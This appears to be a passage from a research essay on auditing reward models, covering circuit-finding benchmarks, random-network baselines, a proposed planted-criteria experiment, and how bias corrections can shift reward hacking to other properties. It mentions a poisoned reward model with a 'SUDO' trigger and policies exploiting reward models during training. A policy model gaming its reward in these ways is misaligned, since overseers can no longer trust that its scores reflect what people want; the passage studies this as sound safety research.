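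The table's first column shows how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other columns cover ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For these, Mueller and colleagues disabled everything outside the proposed circuit and measured how much the output differed from the full model's. They averaged this difference over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is the best score.

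| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Attribution patching only approximates exact patching, so it is strange that it did better on everything except GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are disabled together. The second reason applies equally to attribution patching, so it can't explain the gap. Using too few examples would add noise, which should push the first column towards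 0.5, not down to 0.28. But the random rankings averaged only 0.44, so chance could account for some of the shortfall.

This is only one planted circuit, so I wouldn't conclude that estimates are better than exact interventions. It does show that intervening exactly on each part doesn't guarantee finding the mechanism. The method in the last row uses no interventions and looks for connections where one component's output resembles the next one's input. It recovered the planted circuit almost as well as attribution patching did, but was far worse at reproducing behaviour.

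### When the yardstick is also an intervention

The last three columns of that table depend on disabling everything outside a circuit, which changes the inputs that the circuit receives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this can make a worse circuit look better. They took circuits for 14 tasks, ten of them in networks with a known mechanism, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some components for others. They scored each version by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's while everything else was replaced. Then they checked how often its answers agreed with the full model's on new prompts. (For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they checked how often the answer was right instead.)

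When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse performer on this check higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons between altered circuits, depending on the task. Replacing activations with zeros often made these errors much more common. For the task about years, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher were about 26 percentage points less accurate than the ones it ranked lower. For one of the networks with a known mechanism, using zeros led the score to rank an altered circuit above the true one in 72% of comparisons.

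Search methods can have the same problem. Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by four methods, including attribution patching and one based on exact patching, and the worse circuit had the better score in 13% to 24% of comparisons. They also selected 100 persistent errors and corrected 96 of them by restoring some of the full model's original activations.

The check on new prompts also replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it was bound to favor that kind of replacement over zeros. Probabilities can also move closer to the full model's even when a few answers flip. Neither point accounts for a score that rates a damaged circuit far above the planted one. This is another reason to try more than one replacement value with reward models.

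### Looking where there is nothing to find

A method should also find nothing when nothing is there. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity correlated with the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, an analysis of 50,000 voxels, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, will show about 50 as active even when none are.

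The counterpart in AI is a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues list studies in which attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. They think the main cause is not the number of tests but the number of different explanations that fit the same activations. As a remedy, they propose running the same method on B randomised copies of the network and computing

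$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network})}{B+1}$$

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews on every layer of BERT, a language model, clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. With 20 random networks, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real network has to beat all of them to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The test could therefore miss real differences, and 99 random networks would be better.

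Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar, and it needs some adjustment for reward models. Unlike the salmon, a random network does compute something. A reward model with random weights still returns scores, and they will probably shift when a response gets longer. An experimenter who reports this shift is correct, because length is then one of the model's criteria, even though the model is useless. When an experimenter measures how an intervention affects the score, comparison with a random network can therefore show whether training produced the effect, but not whether the effect exists.

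A more informative comparison would be a reward model trained on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. It would start from the same language model and keep most of what that model had learned, but its training labels would not systematically favor any property. Consistent differences between the two reward models would have to come from the real labels.

### How far this carries over to reward models

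Each field in Pando occupies its own words, so a tool can add up the gradients over "300 horsepower" and treat the total as the importance of horsepower. Length isn't tied to particular words, and correctness may depend on a whole argument, so the success of gradients in Pando may not extend to the criteria that people most want to test. Pando also doesn't vary how strongly the fields are correlated, and correlation causes much of the difficulty with preference data.

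Graded scores also make the comparison harder for internal methods, because they give an outside observer more information than a yes or no. An internal method has to do better than that observer to be worth using. If a reward model's score were a weighted sum of four properties plus a constant, the observer could work out all four weights and the constant from the scores of five well-chosen responses.

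Nobody seems to have compared attribution with intervention on a reward model with planted criteria, though such a study would be easy to miss. The closest study is *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which uses reward models trained on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses their preferences. Sparse autoencoder features separated the affected inputs from normal ones much better than raw hidden states did, and suppressing some of these features restored many of the correct preferences. But the trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share, so it isn't a criterion in the sense used here. The paper also doesn't test which methods could have discovered the trigger.

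### An experiment with planted criteria

Such an experiment would be feasible, since Pando's models are small and there are 720 of them. It could start with 2,000 arithmetic problems, each with a remark from the user, for example that the problem looks hard. A program would assemble 16 responses to each problem from prepared parts, covering every combination of four properties: correct or incorrect, long or short, formatted or plain, and agreeing or disagreeing with the remark. The incorrect versions should carry one wrong number through the working, so that the final answer is consistent with it. For formatting, Sun and colleagues removed only the Markdown symbols, used a program to check that none remained, and read 50 pairs to confirm that the content was the same.

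The researcher would then choose a scoring formula, such as 2 points for correctness, 1 for length and 0 for the rest, and use the Bradley-Terry model to draw a preferred response for each of about 50,000 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs should score responses much as the formula does. Some formulas should include interactions, such as counting length only when the answer is correct. Using 20 formulas, three levels of correlation between agreement and correctness, and three training runs for each combination would produce 180 models.

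A model trained on correlated data may learn to reward agreement even if the formula gives it no weight, so the researcher should compare each method's results with the measured effect of each property on the model's score, rather than with the formula. To measure these effects, the researcher should set aside 400 of the problems, score all 16 versions of each, and calculate how much each property changes the score when the others are held fixed.

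Each method would get the same 500 ordinary pairs, with labels for the four properties and the same correlations as the training data. The researcher would leave out pairs that differ in only one property because they would reveal the rule. Attribution would multiply each property's difference-of-means direction by the head vector. Ablation would remove that direction in a middle layer, and patching would copy it from one response in a pair to the other. The researcher would measure the effects of both in points. Nadaf's library already has tools for attribution and patching. A probe can't estimate points, so the researcher would use it only to test whether the model uses a property, comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on a model trained with shuffled labels. The researcher would also compare the methods with an ordinary regression of the scores on the four properties, which doesn't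 use the model's internals.

The toy model suggests that if the trained model follows the formula exactly, the true effect of agreement is always 0, but the difference-of-means direction used for attribution captures correctness as well as agreement.

| Share of agreeing responses that are correct (the reverse for disagreeing ones) | Effect of agreement according to attribution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
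| 80% | 1.2 points |
| 95% | 1.8 points |

Regression should stay near 0 in all three rows when the formula is a simple sum. If it beats every internal method, a second round should withhold the property labels, because auditors aren't given a list of the right properties to test. Sparse autoencoders might then be useful, but probably not ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on the original language model and found that they reconstructed a reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers. After that, the error grew by orders of magnitude.

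Planting a scoring rule would not test claims about particular components, because training determines how the network computes the rule. Testing those claims would require a network with a specified circuit, like the one Mueller and colleagues used. The obvious circuit to plant is the toy model's length unit with its backup. A method would fail if it reported 0.1 points, the loss from removing the main unit alone, as the whole effect of length.

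## Does a criterion found on test pairs still govern the score during training?

The proposed experiment with planted criteria would measure every effect on responses that a program assembled from the same prepared parts as the training data. But a policy trained against a reward model can drift towards any text that scores well, including text unlike anything the researcher examined.

Developers usually restrain this drift by penalising the policy for departing from the language model it started as, its reference policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

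$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With β = 0.5, training raises the probability of a response about 400-fold relative to one that scores 3 points lower. If 1% of the reference policy's responses score 3 points above all the rest, they will make up 80% of the trained policy's responses. A test set might contain only a handful of the responses that matter most during training.

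Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model, but it defines an implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that this reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. Some of the increase might come from the policy's answers varying more in length, since the same change in reward per word would then explain more of the variance. Still, anyone who checked only the preference data would have missed the correlation.

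### A coefficient describes a model and a set of responses

Lamparth and colleagues give the most general account of this problem in their paper on reward bias substitution. They measure a reward model's linear reliance on several properties by regressing its score on all of them at once. If φ lists the properties of a response, the coefficients are

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

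where the averages run over the audit distribution. A different set of responses can give different coefficients for the same reward model. The coefficients are also associations, so they can include the effects of properties that nobody put in the list.

The simplest way to correct a bias towards property i is to subtract its contribution from every score:

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

After the subtraction, the coefficient of property i on the audit distribution is exactly zero, and the other coefficients are unchanged. This follows from the algebra of regression, whatever the property is and whether or not the correction helps. A developer who reports a zero coefficient on those responses has therefore shown only that the subtraction was done correctly.

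This example uses two properties, length and confident wording. Long responses in the test set tend to be hesitant, so the two properties are negatively correlated. The original reward model adds 1 point for being long if the response is hesitant and 3 points if it is confident. The last column assumes that the reference policy produces the same mix of responses as the test set and that β = 1.

| Response | Share of test set | Original score | Corrected score | Share after training on corrected score |
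|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hesitant | 10% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 1 | 1 | 52% |
| Long, hesitant | 40% | 1 | −1 | 7% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 4 | 2 | 36% |

In the test set, the regression gives equal weight to the effects of 1 and 3, so the coefficient of length is 2. The correction therefore subtracts 2 points from every long response. Length now lowers the score of a hesitant response by 1 and raises that of a confident one by 1, so its coefficient on the test set is 0. But 88% of the trained policy's responses sound confident, so the coefficient of length on them is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

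Replacing the regression with a causal test wouldn't help. If a researcher changed the length of each response but kept its wording equally confident, the average effect would be 0 on the test set and 0.76 on the policy's responses. The effect of length is −1 for hesitant responses and +1 for confident ones in both sets, so the average changes with the share of confident responses. Lamparth and colleagues show that if a score is a plain weighted sum of the listed properties, its coefficients stay the same on every set of responses, but real reward models are unlikely to be that simple.

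The correction reduced the share of long responses to 43%, from the 85% that training on the original score would have produced. It also made confident responses slightly more common, at 88% instead of 85%.

### What test responses can't settle

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The correction succeeds if the true reward (what people actually want) rises and no spurious property changes other than the one it targets. It counts as substitution if another spurious property changes and the true reward doesn't rise, and as overcorrection if the true reward falls but no other spurious property changes.

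They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always tell these outcomes apart, even if it uses the true reward. The proof is a set of examples in which the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, people want only quality, and the correction subtracts length. The three properties are independent in the test responses. The examples differ only in how the properties correlate in the reference policy's responses, so every test result is the same for all of them. The table shows the correction's effect on the trained policy when β = 1, in standard deviations.

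| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Without a reward for length, the policy's responses get shorter by one standard deviation, and any property positively correlated with length in the reference policy's responses falls in proportion. "Substitution" is a slightly odd name for the third row, where confidence goes down, but the definition counts a change in either direction. A correlation of −0.5 would have made confidence go up. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the reference policy's responses, removing the reward for length leaves confidence where it was. The formula therefore shows that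 optimisation pressure needn't move from one property to another, although Lamparth and colleagues often describe it that way.

The proof also assumes that the test responses come from a different source than the reference policy. If they came from the reference policy and β were known, a researcher could reweight them with the formula for the best policy and estimate both changes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that these estimates become unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

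The theorem still allows test scores to be useful. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used another reward model as the true reward. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Test accuracy is therefore a fair guide to which reward model will work better, but it isn't enough to show that a particular correction worked.

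Ranking accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings intact, but a policy trained on the halved scores behaves as if β had doubled. Correcting a bias can also change the size of the scores. If it shrinks them, the policy will stay closer to its reference policy for a reason unrelated to the bias.

A second theorem states that measuring the true reward and all the spurious properties on both policies' responses is enough to identify the outcome. This nearly restates the definitions, which refer to exactly those measurements. The theorem's technical assumptions are mild: rewards and properties have limits, no property is a weighted sum of the others, and each can vary while the others stay fixed. The practical requirements, measuring the true reward and listing every spurious property in advance, are harder to meet. Lamparth and colleagues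 accept that in practice a test can rule out substitution only among the properties it measures.

### Training with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each, and tested them on new questions.

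| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

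The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At the highest setting, the policy also answered far fewer open questions correctly and expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues also measured sycophancy by how often the policy abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it, and found no clear trend.

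They classify this as substitution, with confidence replacing length. This explanation is plausible, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower and a length penalty further discourages hedging. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the drop in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open questions widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. Confidence here is also a probability that the policy outputs when asked a trivia question, which may have little to do with how confident its responses sounded during training.

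Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's score depended more on confidence in the new policy's responses, and they did not count refusals. A strong penalty might instead have damaged the policy's ability to answer open questions, which would be closer to overcorrection. The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. They propose regressing the reward on confidence among responses to the same prompt, with length held constant, which would help show whether the score did come to depend more on confidence.

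### How published corrections hold up

In another experiment, they retested a published correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve of a reward model's scores against answer length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. In one Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23. This could happen if some prompts call for long answers and also get high scores for any answer. The curve would then count a difference between prompts as a reward for length, and subtracting it would penalise length within prompts, where there was little bias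 to remove. Removing a length direction, as Fein and colleagues do, improved the selected answers for four of the five models.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes only from the retest. Twelve others reported better responses from the trained policy but didn't measure enough other properties to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate what the correction did to the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 reported all the evidence that the second theorem requires. That standard is demanding, and a correction may have worked even if the paper didn't meet it, but these papers don't establish whether a bias disappeared or another one took its place.

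*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents Dynalize, a method that looks for behaviours a policy is exploiting during training and penalises them. In one test, the researchers used the behaviours it had found to retrain the reward model. They paired high-scoring responses that showed none of the behaviours with responses to the same prompts that showed at least one, and labelled the first kind "preferred". The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. A policy trained against it still exploited it, and most of the behaviours that Dynalize then found were not on the first list. Lists from two runs against the same reward model might also differ, so repeating the run with the original model would show how much of the change came from the retraining.

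### How this differs from compensation after a lesion

Substitution at first looks like the compensation in the mice that Li and colleagues studied, or in the toy model when h3 takes over from h2. In each case an experimenter removes one thing and something else makes up for it.

But the reward model's weights stay fixed during training, so it gives any particular response the same score at the end as at the beginning. The policy changes over hundreds of updates and writes different responses. Compensation preserves the original function, so a reward model with a backup for length keeps rewarding length. In the training experiment, by contrast, the responses did get shorter, and the harm appeared in properties that the penalty didn't cover.

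The two problems therefore need different tests. Removing h2 and h3 together exposes the backup on the same responses, but no ablation on those responses can show what a policy will write later. To find that out, a researcher has to train a policy, or at least select the highest-scoring of many answers, and examine the output.

The dormant unit h5 from the discussion of patching shows why. The toy model's score includes the term 2·h5, but h5 is 0 on every test response. Attribution therefore assigns it no credit, a probe can't extract any information from it, and neither ablating it nor patching it between two test responses changes the score. If the policy produces a phrase that sets h5 to 1, the score rises by 2 points, as much as for a correct answer, and training will make the phrase common. A researcher who repeated the same four tests on responses from several stages of training might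 then detect h5.
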